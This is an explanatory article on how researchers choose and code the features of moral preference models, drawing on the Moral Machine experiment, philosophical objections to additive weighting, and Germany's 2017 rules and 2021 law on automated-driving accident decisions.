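# Choosing the Features of a Moral Preference Model

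## What is a moral preference model, and where are its features chosen?

A moral preference model is a statistical model that predicts which of two options people will judge morally better. To build one, researchers show people dilemmas, record their choices, and use those choices to estimate how much each property of the options counts. A dilemma here is a short description of a situation with two possible outcomes, each bad for somebody. For example, a self-driving car whose brakes have failed will hit one group of people or another, or a hospital has one kidney and two patients who need it. Researchers collect these judgements through surveys, games or interviews, a process called elicitation. The question is often a forced choice, which allows only "save A" or "save B".

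Whoever writes the dilemmas decides which properties differ between the two options. Each property that varies, such as the age of the people at risk, is an attribute. A feature is an attribute expressed as a number so that a statistical model can use it. Age, for example, could be coded as 1 for a child and 0 for anyone else, or as age in years. The features a model may use make up its feature set, and each has a weight, a number that gives how strongly, and in which direction, the feature affects the predicted choice.

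### From features to a predicted choice

Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, describe the usual calculation for driving dilemmas. It begins by giving each option a score, called its utility and written U. To get the score, multiply each feature by its weight and add up the results:

U(A) = (weight 1 × feature 1 of A) + (weight 2 × feature 2 of A) + …

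The difference between the two scores then goes through the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1:

P(people choose A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(U(A) − U(B)))

If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. A lead of 1 for option A gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. The probability never reaches 0 or 100%, so the model allows for people who disagree with the majority or who would answer differently on another day. Statisticians call this model of paired choices the Bradley–Terry model.

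Suppose a model has two features with invented weights: 0.5 for each person spared, and a further 0.6 for each child among them. Option A spares three adults and scores 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. Option B spares two children and scores 2 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.6 = 2.2. The difference, A minus B, is −0.7, and the sigmoid of −0.7 is about 0.33, so the model predicts that about one person in three will spare the adults. If "child" is removed from the feature set, the scores become 1.5 and 1.0, and the predicted share for the adults rises to 62%. In practice the researchers would re-estimate the remaining weight, but any positive weight would still make the model favour the three adults.

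A computer finds the real weights by searching for the set that would have made the recorded choices most probable. If people pick the side with children more often than they would if only headcounts mattered, the weight on "child" goes up. Only differences between the options affect this search, because a feature with the same value on both sides cancels out of the subtraction.

Some evidence links the scores to people's judgement. Kim and colleagues looked at 22,451 answers from 1,727 Americans and found that respondents took longest over the dilemmas for which the model predicted a nearly even split. They read this as evidence that the model describes how people resolve dilemmas. A more cautious reading is that the gap in scores is a fair measure of how hard a dilemma is, since people could find the same dilemmas hard without adding up weights in their heads.

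The same calculation appears in work unrelated to driving. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) applies the comparison of utilities to choices between two kidney patients. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) describes the weighted sum and the sigmoid as the standard preference model for training chatbots on people's comparisons of answers.

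### The Moral Machine

Much of the data for models of this kind comes from the Moral Machine, a website that a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology opened in June 2016. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions from visitors in 233 countries and territories. Every dilemma on the site involves a self-driving car whose brakes suddenly fail. The car kills one group of one to five characters if it stays on course and another if it swerves. Visitors click on the outcome they prefer.

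The site draws its groups from 20 characters, including men and women, elderly people, a boy and a girl, a baby in a stroller, a pregnant woman, doctors, athletes, executives, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. Each session has 13 dilemmas. One uses a random mixture of characters. The other 12 test six attributes of the characters (species, number, age, gender, physical fitness and social status), with two dilemmas for each. These 12 also randomly vary three attributes of the situation, for nine attributes in all: whether the car kills a group by staying on course or by swerving, whether the group's members are passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. The designers counted 1,421,927 combinations of characters and 18 arrangements of the situation, for a total of about 26 million possible dilemmas.

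Each visitor sees only a small fraction of the 26 million dilemmas, so the analysis has to average across them. The main result for each attribute is an average marginal component effect (AMCE), which is the change in the probability that people choose an option when that attribute changes, averaged over all the others. For age, the researchers take the dilemmas that set younger characters against older ones, whatever the traffic signal and whichever way the car is heading. They subtract the share of cases in which visitors spared the older group from the share in which they spared the younger group, and get 0.49. Since sparing one group means killing the other, the two shares add up to 100%, so a gap of 49 points means that visitors spared the younger group about three times in four.

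*The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024) lists all nine effects. The last column below gives each effect as a share, converted as just described.

| Attribute | Favoured side | AMCE | Approximate share of choices for that side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species | Humans over pets | 0.58 | 79% |
| Number | More lives over fewer | 0.51 | 76% |
| Age | Young over old | 0.49 | 75% |
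| Lawfulness | Legal over illegal crossing | 0.35 | 68% |
| Social status | Higher over lower | 0.35 | 68% |
| Fitness | Fit over large | 0.16 | 58% |
| Gender | Women over men | 0.12 | 56% |
| Relation to the car | Pedestrians over passengers | 0.10 | 55% |
| Intervention | Staying over swerving | 0.06 | 53% |

Awad and colleagues identify the top three as possible building blocks for machine ethics, or at least as topics that policymakers have to consider. They describe the effects for gender, fitness and status as weaker but clear. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, distinguish personal features, which concern who someone is, from structural features of the situation, such as the number of people at risk. They argue that forcing people to choose makes them appear to favor unequal treatment more than they do.

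An AMCE is easy to over-interpret. It is an average, so different populations can produce the same figure. An AMCE of 0.49 for sparing the young would result if three quarters of visitors always spared them, or if every visitor did so three times in four. The figure also depends on which options the designers put side by side. In the published data, a dilemma about gender always sets men against women. The site later added some dilemmas with similar groups on both sides, and Awad and colleagues expect that giving these equal representation would halve five of the nine effects, including those for age and gender, even if nobody's opinions changed.

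The estimated effect of one attribute also depends on the mix of the others. *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis* (de la Cuesta, Egami and Imai, 2022) reanalyzes an experiment on American voters that had combined the traits of imaginary candidates at random, with every combination equally likely. The original study found almost no effect of a congressional candidate's gender. When de la Cuesta and colleagues weighted the candidates to resemble actual members of Congress, women had a disadvantage as Republicans and an advantage as Democrats. The Moral Machine's mix of doctors, dogs and red lights likewise comes from its designers' generating rules and has no counterpart in accident statistics.

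The visitors who made these choices found the site by themselves. Among those who filled in its optional survey, most were male, most had been to college, and most were in their twenties or thirties. When Awad and colleagues reweighted the American answers to match census data on age, gender, income and education, the direction and order of the effects held, except for the small effect on pedestrians and passengers. This is reassuring about the four traits they could match.

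An AMCE also differs from a weight in the utility formula. An AMCE summarises the choices people made across one collection of dilemmas, while a full set of weights lets a researcher predict the answer to a dilemma that nobody has judged yet. Researchers have used the Moral Machine data to estimate both AMCEs and weights.

### Four points at which someone chooses

Any two options differ in countless ways, so choices alone do not reveal which features belong on the list, and someone has to narrow it. Wojtowicz and colleagues give the example of a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. Brown's small classes probably influenced the choice, and its earlier place in the alphabet did not, but the standard model treats both differences as equally plausible reasons if both are among its features.

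That narrowing is value-laden, meaning that nobody can do it without assuming something about what matters morally. Many other design decisions are not. For example, the Moral Machine randomizes which outcome appears on the left of the screen so that visitors' handedness does not skew the results, and a person with any moral outlook could accept that reason. Leaving the number of lives out of a model, however, is value-laden because it treats one death and five as equivalent. A value-laden choice need not be prejudiced or mistaken, and almost everyone may share the assumption behind it.

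Designers make this kind of choice about features at four points, beginning with the attributes that the dilemmas vary. A model cannot learn a weight for an attribute that never differs between the options, however much people care about it. The Moral Machine varies gender and fitness but not race, religion or disability. Its designers also left out uncertainty about who would die, to keep the project tractable, and family ties between the visitor and the characters, because their earlier work had found no strong effect of such ties. But a designer with room for only nine attributes must still judge which nine are most worth including. In medicine, *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) took its patient features from earlier studies of kidney allocation, in which members of the public had treated the number of dependents and a criminal record as relevant alongside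 medical facts. The people who designed those studies therefore made part of the choice.

Such lists can stay in use for a long time. In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2026) put thousands of generated dilemmas to 75 configurations of language models and measured how far their nine AMCEs were from the human ones. Each tenfold increase in model size was associated with a distance about 21% shorter. Here, being closer to human preferences means being closer on the nine attributes that the Moral Machine's designers picked.

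The next step, coding, turns attributes into features. Kim and colleagues start with a 24-entry description of each outcome, covering the characters and facts such as a red light, and convert it into 18 more abstract features. A female doctor becomes "female" plus "doctor". The conversion assumes that being old, for instance, adds the same amount to the score for a man as for a woman. In tests on choices that the model had not seen, abstract features predicted better than separate weights for each character. But better prediction does not show that "doctor" is a proper moral category. Kim and colleagues explain the feature by calling a doctor a rare and valuable member of society, which is a moral view, and the Moral Machine's own sorting of characters by "social value" rests on similar judgements. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) codes the same data differently, fitting 24 weights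 for each of 137 countries.

Analysts then decide which of the coded features to include in the fitted model, and they may leave out some of what respondents saw. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) treats each Moral Machine answer as a choice between two groups drawn from the 20 character types, and leaves out the traffic signal. A visitor who consistently spared whoever was crossing on green would therefore look erratic. Awad and colleagues made a smaller omission when they estimated the effect of social status. They dropped the dilemmas with doctors, pregnant women or criminals and compared homeless people only with executives. They found a similar effect when they used the fuller data.

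Last, someone decides which features may affect a real decision. A feature's weight describes what people chose in a survey and does not by itself determine a rule for cars or hospitals. Awad and colleagues state that they do not endorse valuing some humans above others, and that their strong result for age does not oblige policymakers to let cars favour children. In 2017, Germany's ethics commission on automated driving had already prohibited any distinction by personal features such as age (Rule 9). *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) leaves the regulation of such trade-offs to policy experts, who should know what the public prefers and be ready to justify departing from it. The 2025 kidney study separated survey answers from policy less sharply. Its interviewers asked participants to imagine themselves as the decision makers and to remember that they were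 also recommending policy for future allocations, so a participant who called a criminal record relevant was both describing a personal judgement and proposing a rule.

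## How does the feature list decide moral questions before any weight is estimated?

Suppose a model of driving dilemmas has only one feature, the number of people spared. It will give five executives the same score as five homeless people, and five passengers the same score as five pedestrians, whatever respondents answer. Its makers have adopted a moral theory in which every life counts equally and nothing else matters. Respondents' answers affect only how strongly the number of people spared influences the prediction. Moral assumptions are harder to see in longer feature lists. Researchers make them when they omit a feature, code an attribute, rank its levels or add the features up.

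### Leaving a feature out

Leaving a feature out of the utility formula has exactly the same effect as including it with a weight of zero. A zero can also come out of the data, when an attribute varies between the options and people's choices do not respond to it. That zero is a finding, and new answers could overturn it. When researchers omit the feature, the zero is an assumption that no number of answers can change. Both models make the same predictions, so nobody can tell from the predictions alone whether the respondents judged a feature irrelevant or the researchers did. (A feature still on the list may pick up some of the missing feature's influence if the two tend to occur together.)

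A model's error rate does not show whether a feature is missing, let alone which one. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* tests the effect of missing features with simulated respondents, who weigh a full set of features while the learning method sees only some of them. The more features are missing, the less often the fitted model agrees with the respondent about new pairs. In a simulation, however, the researchers know the full list. With real people, errors can also come from inconsistent answers, so even a model with a complete list would make mistakes. When Boerstler and colleagues showed participants the same pairs of kidney patients several times, participants departed from their own usual answer to some pairs 10% to 18% of the time.

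Designers can also include an attribute but hold it constant. In the Moral Machine's dilemmas, every character the car hits dies. According to Awad and colleagues, the site has icons for injury and an unknown outcome, but only visitors who design their own scenarios can use them. The main data therefore contain no information about how many injuries people would accept to prevent one death.

Even an attribute that varies may vary in only one way. To test whether visitors spare the larger group, the designers put the same set of characters on both sides and then add at least one more to one side. In these dilemmas, visitors therefore never have to choose between three elderly people and two children. The extra characters can be any of the 20, so a visitor may face a choice between a man and a man with a cat. The designers call this dimension "utilitarianism", after the theory that the right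 act produces the most total well-being. But almost anyone who thinks that numbers matter would spare the larger group here, including people who reject utilitarianism.

### Turning characters into features

Coding decides what the remaining features mean. Kim and colleagues get from characters to abstract features by multiplying the number of characters of each type by a matrix, a table of ones and zeros that records which features each character has. Here is a small matrix of the same kind, covering five characters and five features:

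| Feature | Elderly man | Elderly woman | Girl | Female doctor | Dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Young | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Female | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Doctor | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Non-human | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

An option that spares two elderly men and a girl gets a 2 for "old", a 1 for "young", a 1 for "female" and a 0 for every other feature. Its utility score is w · (AΘ), where Θ is the list of characters, A is the matrix that converts them into these feature values, and w is the list of weights.

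The full matrix has 18 rows and 24 columns. The computer estimates one weight per row, and the researchers supply all 432 ones and zeros. Most of these entries are uncontroversial, since nobody disputes that an elderly woman is old and female. The moral decisions lie mainly in the choice of rows. A row for "doctor" lets a person's job raise or lower the score, and without that row a female doctor would count simply as a woman. Characters with identical columns get identical scores. A cat in the small matrix above would have the same column as the dog, so a respondent who always spared cats and never dogs would appear to be choosing at random between them. In their model, Kim and colleagues fix the step from observable data to abstract features in advance, and they name it as a subject for further work.

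The way features are counted also involves assumptions. Kim and colleagues code three pedestrians crossing on red as a 3 for "red light", so their model counts the offence once per person. It could instead count it once per group. Suppose that people comparing one pedestrian with another give each life a weight of 0.5 and crossing on red a weight of −0.4. A car must then hit either five people crossing on red or two crossing on green. The two crossing on green score 1.0. If the offence counts once per person, the five crossing on red score 5 × (0.5 − 0.4) = 0.5, and the model predicts that 38% of people will spare them. If it counts once per group, they score 2.5 − 0.4 = 2.1, and the prediction rises to 75%.

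Researchers cannot tell which coding is right from dilemmas with one pedestrian on each side, because the two codings are identical for a group of one. The Moral Machine's groups have up to five members, so its data can help researchers choose between the codings if they think to try both.

### Childhood or years of age?

The same problem arises with age, where it matters more for policy. Suppose every dilemma in a training set pits an 8-year-old against a 75-year-old, and most people save the child. One researcher codes age as "child: yes or no" and estimates a weight of 2.0. Another codes it as how many years younger one person is than the other and estimates a weight of 0.03 per year. The first model gives the child a lead of 2.0, and the second gives a lead of 67 × 0.03 = 2.01. After the sigmoid, both predict a probability of 0.88 that people will save the child, and no test on dilemmas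 of this kind could distinguish them.

The models give different results when both people are adults. Neither a 30-year-old nor a 60-year-old is a child, so the lead in the first model is zero. In the model with years, it is 30 × 0.03 = 0.9.

| Dilemma | "Child" feature, weight 2.0 | "Years younger" feature, weight 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| 8-year-old or 75-year-old | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 30-year-old or 60-year-old | 0.50 | 0.71 |

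Each coding fits a different moral idea. Someone may think children have a special claim to protection because they are vulnerable and depend on adults. That person has no reason to prefer a 30-year-old to a 60-year-old. Someone else may think a younger person loses more years of life by dying, which is a reason to prefer the 30-year-old as well. People with either view would have given the same answers in the training set. The researcher who picked the coding chose between the two views for every pair of adults, perhaps without noticing.

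More varied dilemmas would help. The Moral Machine sorts its characters into children, adults and elderly people, and its dilemmas about age can compare any two of these groups. A researcher can therefore check whether visitors spare adults over elderly people, which a "child" feature alone could not explain. An average over all three pairings would hide whether they do. Since the characters have no age in years, even the full data cannot show whether people distinguish between a 30-year-old and a 45-year-old.

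Medical studies sometimes leave out age and describe the benefit of treatment instead. In a kidney comparison that *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning* reproduces, both patients would gain 25 years of life from a transplant. They differ in weekly working hours, elderly dependents and time on the waiting list. The profiles do not give their ages. If two patients would gain equally from a kidney, this coding treats them equally even if one is 30 years older. A respondent who thinks the younger patient has had less of a life so far cannot express that view.

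A researcher could also code age as a cut-off, such as "over 50". *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning* simulates respondents who use such if-then rules, and people interviewed about kidney allocation describe similar thresholds. A single weight per year cannot reproduce a cut-off because it makes the step from 50 to 51 as important as the step from 30 to 31.

### Ranking people by "social value"

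Some attributes have levels that someone must put in order before visitors see a dilemma. The *Nature* article on the Moral Machine reports an effect for social status. Its supplement describes the underlying dimension as "social value" and sorts nine characters into three levels:

| Low | Neutral | High |
|---|---|---|
| Homeless person, criminal | Man, woman | Pregnant woman, male executive, female executive, male doctor, female doctor |

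A dilemma about social value consists of one to five pairs of characters from different levels, with the lower-ranked member of each pair on one side and the higher-ranked member on the other. The three levels allow 24 pairings. The article's comparison of homeless people with executives uses only two of these pairings, according to the supplement, to focus more cleanly on social status.

This ranking restricted the comparisons visitors could make. No dilemma of this type sets a homeless person against a criminal, or a doctor against an executive, because the two people in each pair share a level. Visitors could still disagree with the ranking. If most of them had spared the homeless people, the effect would have been negative.

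It also gave one name to choices that people can make for very different reasons. A visitor may spare a pregnant woman because two lives seem to be at stake, a doctor because doctors save others, and a law-abiding man over a criminal because the criminal seems to deserve less protection. None of these reasons requires believing that some people are worth more than others, yet a pooled analysis would count each choice as a preference for higher social value. Comparing only executives with homeless people removes most of this mixture, but the two groups still differ in wealth, work and housing, so even "status" is an interpretation of what visitors responded to.

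In a footnote to the ranking, Awad and colleagues explain that "social value" refers to how people widely perceive the characters, and decline to endorse "the valuation of any humans above others". This position is coherent, because a researcher can use a ranking to study a prejudice without sharing it. But the footnote cites no measurement of that perception. The designers ranked the characters by their own sense of what other people think. The effect for social status later gave the ranking some support, but that effect covers only two of the 24 pairings.

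### Why these attributes?

Awad (2017), in *Moral Machine*, a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, explains the list. Earlier studies of self-driving cars had covered only a few of the factors that might matter besides the number of lives. Awad adds the difference between passengers and pedestrians. Awad also adds the difference between acting and failing to act, because experiments with human decision makers had found a strong preference for not acting. The list includes traffic law because people might think that a jaywalker has a weaker claim than someone who crosses legally. It includes age, gender, fitness and social status because they might affect how likely a person seems to survive or how valuable that person seems to society. The passage gives no reason for setting humans against pets.

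Chance of survival and value to society are different grounds for a choice. A rescuer who picks the person more likely to live may value everyone equally and want the rescue to succeed. But in the dilemmas that visitors judge, the outcome is certain, so an athlete has no better chance than anyone else. If visitors took the dilemmas literally, survival odds can't explain why they spared athletes. They may have been thinking of value to society or remaining years of life, or they may just like fit people.

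The site also had to attract a mass audience. Awad required a short, visually engaging experience that visitors would want to share, ending with a summary that acts as a "personality mirror". The thesis defends the unexplained brake failure partly by arguing that a realistic account of a technical fault would be hard to visualise and would make the site less likely to spread. The same pressure probably affected the choice of attributes, since a walking stick or a red light is easier to show in a small picture than a promise or a person's consent to a risk.

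Critics objected that cars could barely recognise anything about pedestrians beyond their number, and certainly not their jobs or pregnancies. Awad replies that such characteristics affect people's judgement and will therefore affect how the public reacts to an accident. Detailed characters also let researchers detect inconsistencies in people's preferences. These are good reasons to ask about doctors in a survey, but not to have a car act on the answers.

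Visitors disagreed about whether some of the attributes belonged on the list. The site's optional survey had a slider for each attribute. Some sliders ran from "does not matter" to "matters a lot", and others ran between two kinds of character. Awad found that answers about fitness and social value split between always saving the favoured group and treating the attribute as irrelevant, while answers about lawfulness were spread across the range from no importance to great importance. Awad calls the results preliminary, but they suggest that many visitors would have given fitness no weight.

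### Do features add up?

Awad also defends the artificial simplicity of the dilemmas, arguing that to learn what people think of a general principle, researchers should vary one condition that tests it and keep everything else fixed. Philosophers often argue in the same way, and *The additive fallacy* (Kagan, 1988) challenges the assumption behind this method.

The best-known example comes from the philosopher James Rachels. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath to gain an inheritance. Jones intends to do the same, but finds his cousin already drowning and simply watches. Rachels thinks that Jones behaves as badly as Smith, and concludes that killing is in itself no worse than letting someone die. Kagan replies, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, that this inference works only if a morally relevant factor makes a difference in every pair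 of cases that differ only in that factor. That holds only if the moral status of an act is a sum of separate amounts, one from each factor.

Kagan has two objections to this additive assumption. In another pair of cases, also identical except that one is a killing and the other a letting die, the killing may seem far worse. If both pairs are good evidence, they show that killing both is and is not worse in itself, so the method must be at fault. Kagan also asks why the factors should add up when they could multiply or combine in some other way.

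The utility formula of a standard moral preference model makes the additive assumption, meaning that it adds the weighted features together. A kidney example shows why Kagan's question about multiplication matters. Suppose that each year of life gained has a weight of 0.2 and each year on the waiting list a weight of 0.4. Patient A has waited ten years but would gain nothing from the kidney, and scores 4.0. Patient B has waited one year and would gain ten years of life, and scores 2.0 + 0.4 = 2.4. The model predicts that 83% of people will give the kidney to Patient A, whom it cannot help. However small the positive weight on waiting, a long enough wait will outweigh the other patient's benefit. If the features were multiplied, a benefit of zero would make the score zero, however long the wait.

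The Moral Machine is less exposed to Kagan's first objection than Rachels is, because its results are averages over thousands of different backgrounds, so one unusual background cannot determine them. But an average can hide the fact that a feature counts for an act in some cases and against it in others. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy holds that moral reasons in general behave this way. On his view, called holism about reasons, a feature that counts in favour of one act may count against another and make no difference to a third. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* gives the example of breaking the law. Illegality is usually a reason against doing something, but it can be a reason in favour when the act is a protest against a law that interferes in private life.

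Holists claim that a reason can lose its force in some situations, not just be outweighed by other reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) gives the example of a remark that is funny but also offensive. On one view, the humour still counts in the remark's favour, but the offence counts more heavily against it. A holist can say that the offence removes the value of the humour. A preference model can represent the first view with constant weights, including a large negative one for offence, but the holist's view requires the weight of humour to change with the situation.

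An average effect would not reveal such a change. If a feature raised an option's score by 1 in half the dilemmas and lowered it by 1 in the other half, with everything else equal, people would choose the option with this feature 73% of the time in the first half and 27% in the second. The average would be 50%, the same as for a feature nobody cared about.

### Interaction terms and their price

Modellers have a practical reply, which is to add an interaction term, a new feature made by multiplying two existing ones. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning* gives the example of someone who thinks that a kidney patient's dependents matter more if the patient is young. With invented weights, the relevant part of the score could be:

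0.2 × dependents + 0.3 × (dependents × young)

Here "young" is 1 for a young patient and 0 for anyone else. Three dependents add 0.6 to an older patient's score and 1.5 to a young patient's. If the second weight were −0.3, dependents would count in favour of an older patient and slightly against a young one, so the formula can reproduce the reversals Dancy describes. In the same paper, when the simulated respondents used interactions and the fitted model had none, the model's accuracy fell as the number of interactions grew.

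The philosophical version of this reply is that moral principles can contain conditions. Keeping a promise is a reason for an act, unless the promise was to do something immoral or was made under duress. Generalists, who think that morality rests on principles, can accept that context matters but hold that it matters in a regular way, which a longer principle could state. Dancy answers that the conditions are not part of the reason. The absence of duress allows a promise to count as a reason, but it is not why anyone keeps the promise.

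This objection matters mainly when someone reads the weights as a list of people's reasons. A reader can't tell from a weight on "dependents × young" whether respondents see youth as a reason of its own or as a condition that makes the dependents matter more. The objection has little bearing on how well a model predicts, since a product of two features can improve a forecast whatever role each one plays in a person's thinking.

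How much a model needs interaction terms depends on which features it already has. Keeling's *A dilemma for reasons additivity* describes a bomb with one switch in London and another in Chicago. It explodes only if the switches are in opposite positions. Both are now up, and two villains are each trying to reach one and flip it. People ought to panic if exactly one villain succeeds, but not if both or neither do. A model might code each villain's success as 1 and failure as −1, and output "panic" when the weighted sum is zero or more. If both succeed, the score is the sum of the two weights, which must be negative. If both fail, the score is that sum with its sign reversed, which must also be negative. No pair of weights can satisfy both conditions.

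Keeling notes that defenders of the additive assumption can reply that the features are wrong. The reason to panic is that the bomb will explode, and if "the bomb will explode" is a feature, one positive weight is enough. An interaction term also works, because the product of the two original features is −1 exactly when one villain succeeds and the other fails. A person can therefore save the additive assumption from this counterexample by redescribing the case, but only if they already know which combination of facts matters morally.

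Learning which features interact takes a lot of data. The 18 features in Kim and colleagues' model form 153 possible pairs and 816 possible groups of three. A visitor to the Moral Machine answers 13 dilemmas in a session, far too few to estimate a separate weight for every pair. Researchers can pool many visitors' answers, but the results describe the group's average and may miss interactions that matter only to some of its members. They can also let an algorithm search for useful combinations, or choose a few by hand. Choosing combinations by hand is a moral judgement, just as choosing the individual features was. If a modeller includes a term for children crossing on red but none for elderly people crossing on red, the model can penalise jaywalking less when the pedestrian is a child, but it can't make the same adjustment for an elderly pedestrian.

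## Which of age, gender, status, species and lawfulness may count?

Few people think that a feature matters for its own sake. Someone who wants a car to spare a child rather than a pensioner is usually thinking of another fact, such as how many years the child would lose. Anyone arguing for counting a feature must therefore identify a fact that matters morally and give some reason to think that the feature is a good enough sign of it. Critics can deny either part. Many opponents of counting age agree that losing fifty years is worse for a person than losing five, but deny that this gives anyone a stronger claim to rescue. Opponents of counting social status often add that a car cannot detect who is useful to society.

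### Germany's rules for automated driving

In 2016 Germany's transport minister appointed fourteen people to draw up ethical guidelines for automated cars. A former constitutional judge led the group, which included philosophers, lawyers, engineers, a Catholic bishop and managers from Daimler and Volkswagen. It published 20 rules (Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, 2017), two of which deal directly with features that the Moral Machine varies.

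Rule 7 gives human life top priority among the interests that the law protects. Manufacturers must program cars to accept harm to animals or property if this prevents injury to a person. When an accident is unavoidable, Rule 9 strictly prohibits "any distinction based on personal features (age, gender, physical or mental constitution)". Physical constitution covers the Moral Machine's fitness attribute. Social status isn't listed, but the rule prohibits any such distinction, so the list is most naturally read as a set of examples. Crossing on red is an action, so it fits poorly under "personal features", and none of the 20 rules mentions jaywalking.

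Rule 9 is based partly on a 2006 judgment by Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, which struck down a law that would have let the air force shoot down hijacked airliners. The court reasoned that sacrificing innocent passengers to save others would treat them as mere instruments, so Rule 9 also prohibits offsetting victims against one another. Yet under the same rule, general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. The Ethics Commission reconciles the two positions by considering the situation before any accident, when nobody knows who the victims will be. A program that lowers everyone's risk equally is then in everyone's interest, including that of the people it later harms. The commission compares this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand.

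The same reasoning counts against using most personal features. A program that favours women raises men's relative risk as soon as a manufacturer installs it, and every man knows that the rule disadvantages him. The members could not agree on one other case, in which several people are already in immediate danger and the only question is how many the car will save.

In 2021 the German parliament wrote the core of both rules into the Road Traffic Act. Section 1e requires the accident-avoidance system of a self-driving car to put human life first. If the car cannot avoid endangering one person or another, the system may not weigh them by personal characteristics.

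Set beside the choices of the Moral Machine's visitors, the 2017 rules look like this:

| Attribute | Side that visitors favoured | German rules of 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Species | Humans (79%) | Rule 7 requires this |
| Number | More lives (76%) | Rule 9 may permit this |
| Age | Young (75%) | Rule 9 prohibits this |
| Lawfulness | Legal crossing (68%) | No rule addresses this |
| Social status | Higher (68%) | Rule 9 prohibits this, on the natural reading |
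| Fitness | Fit (58%) | Rule 9 prohibits this |
| Gender | Women (56%) | Rule 9 prohibits this |

The clash over age is the largest. Awad and colleagues report that the four characters visitors spared most often were the baby, the girl, the boy and the pregnant woman. They expect a government that gives children no special status to face a strong backlash when a car kills children. A minister should plan for that backlash, but the prediction does not show that a child has a stronger claim to life than anyone else.

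### Gender and social status

Nearly every current moral theory assumes that people have equal moral worth. The philosopher Jaques calls this assumption "table stakes" for moral and political theory in *Why the moral machine is a monster*. Utilitarians share it, since they count a given amount of well-being equally no matter whose it is. Anyone who wants gender to count therefore has to identify some other fact that it stands for.

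The best argument for counting gender is that women live longer than men on average, so a woman of 60 can expect to lose slightly more years by dying than a man of 60. But this applies a group average to individuals who may differ greatly from it. Life expectancy also varies with wealth and, in many countries, ethnicity, so the same argument would favour the rich and the longer-lived ethnic group, which few people would accept. The older custom of saving "women and children first" relied on the idea that women need men's protection, which is hard to defend as a general claim about adults crossing a road.

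The best argument for counting social status is that some people are more useful to others. A doctor who survives, for example, can go on to treat patients. Governments reasoned similarly when they offered health workers early vaccination against COVID-19. But that policy favored one occupation during an emergency that made its work scarce, and it aimed to benefit patients of every rank, so it does not support sparing executives over homeless people.

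Jaques objects to the categories themselves. She asks why any businessperson should rank above every teacher, and notes that many homeless people are combat veterans. The label "criminal" covers both a person with a marijuana conviction and a neo-Nazi mass murderer. She adds that a car could not tell these people apart, since some cancer researchers dress like homeless people and some serial killers wear expensive suits.

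Jaques also borrows an argument from the philosopher James Lenman. A kind young doctor might save the life of a man who becomes a second Hitler, so nobody can know whose survival would be better for the world. The same reasoning would count against saving five pedestrians over one, since one of the five might become a tyrant, yet most people still think it better to save the five. If people may act on the effects they can foresee, a doctor's usefulness remains a consideration. Her objections to the categories do not depend on Lenman's argument.

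The country data give another reason to doubt that status and gender should count. Awad and colleagues found that visitors from countries with more economic inequality favoured high-status characters more strongly, with a correlation of 0.41 across 98 countries. The preference for women was stronger in countries where women have better health and survival relative to men (0.29 across 104 countries). Neither correlation establishes a cause, but a preference for executives that rises with a country's inequality may reflect what people are used to, and that possibility weakens it as evidence that status matters morally. Few writers on automated driving defend either feature.

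### Age

Age has far more serious defenders. On the life-years view, death is worse for the young because they lose more future life, and a rescuer should prevent the larger loss. The "fair innings" argument is based on the years a person has already lived. An innings is a turn to bat in cricket, and the health economist Alan Williams argued in 1997 that many people see a normal lifespan in a similar way. On this view, someone who dies at 30 has missed part of a fair share of life, while someone of 85 has already had it.

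In *The Value of Life* (1985), the philosopher John Harris discussed the fair innings argument and also set out a rival view, on which age gives no one a stronger claim. Everyone who wants to go on living has the rest of their life to lose, and nobody knows how long that will be. A person of 80 may want to live as much as a person of 20. On this view, treating older people as if they had a weaker claim fails to respect them as equals.

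Under both the life-years and fair innings views, a child should usually be saved before a pensioner. The two views can lead to different choices in a hospital, where doctors can estimate how long a patient will live. The table uses a simple version of fair innings with an age threshold of 70, below which everyone has the same claim to be saved.

| Who can be saved | Life-years | Fair innings at 70 | Equal claim to the rest of life |
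|---|---|---|---|
| Age 60 with 22 years left, or age 80 with 8 | The 60-year-old | The 60-year-old | No preference |
| Age 30 with 50 years left, or age 60 with 22 | The 30-year-old | No preference | No preference |
| Age 25 with 2 years left, or age 75 with 12 | The 75-year-old | The 25-year-old | No preference |

A modeller who codes age as a single number cannot tell which of these views respondents hold. The life-years view gives lower priority to people whose disability or chronic illness shortens their life expectancy, even if they are young, and many of its supporters dislike this consequence. Fair innings avoids it because it counts the years a person has already had.

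Age also differs from gender in that everyone who lives long enough is first young and then old. A rule that favours the young could therefore treat people equally over their whole lives, since each person would gain from it early and lose later. The philosopher Norman Daniels developed a related argument for distributing health care by age. The argument is weakest during the transition, because people who are 75 when a country adopts the rule would be disadvantaged without ever having had its protection. Those who die young of other causes would only have benefited, but few people would object to that.

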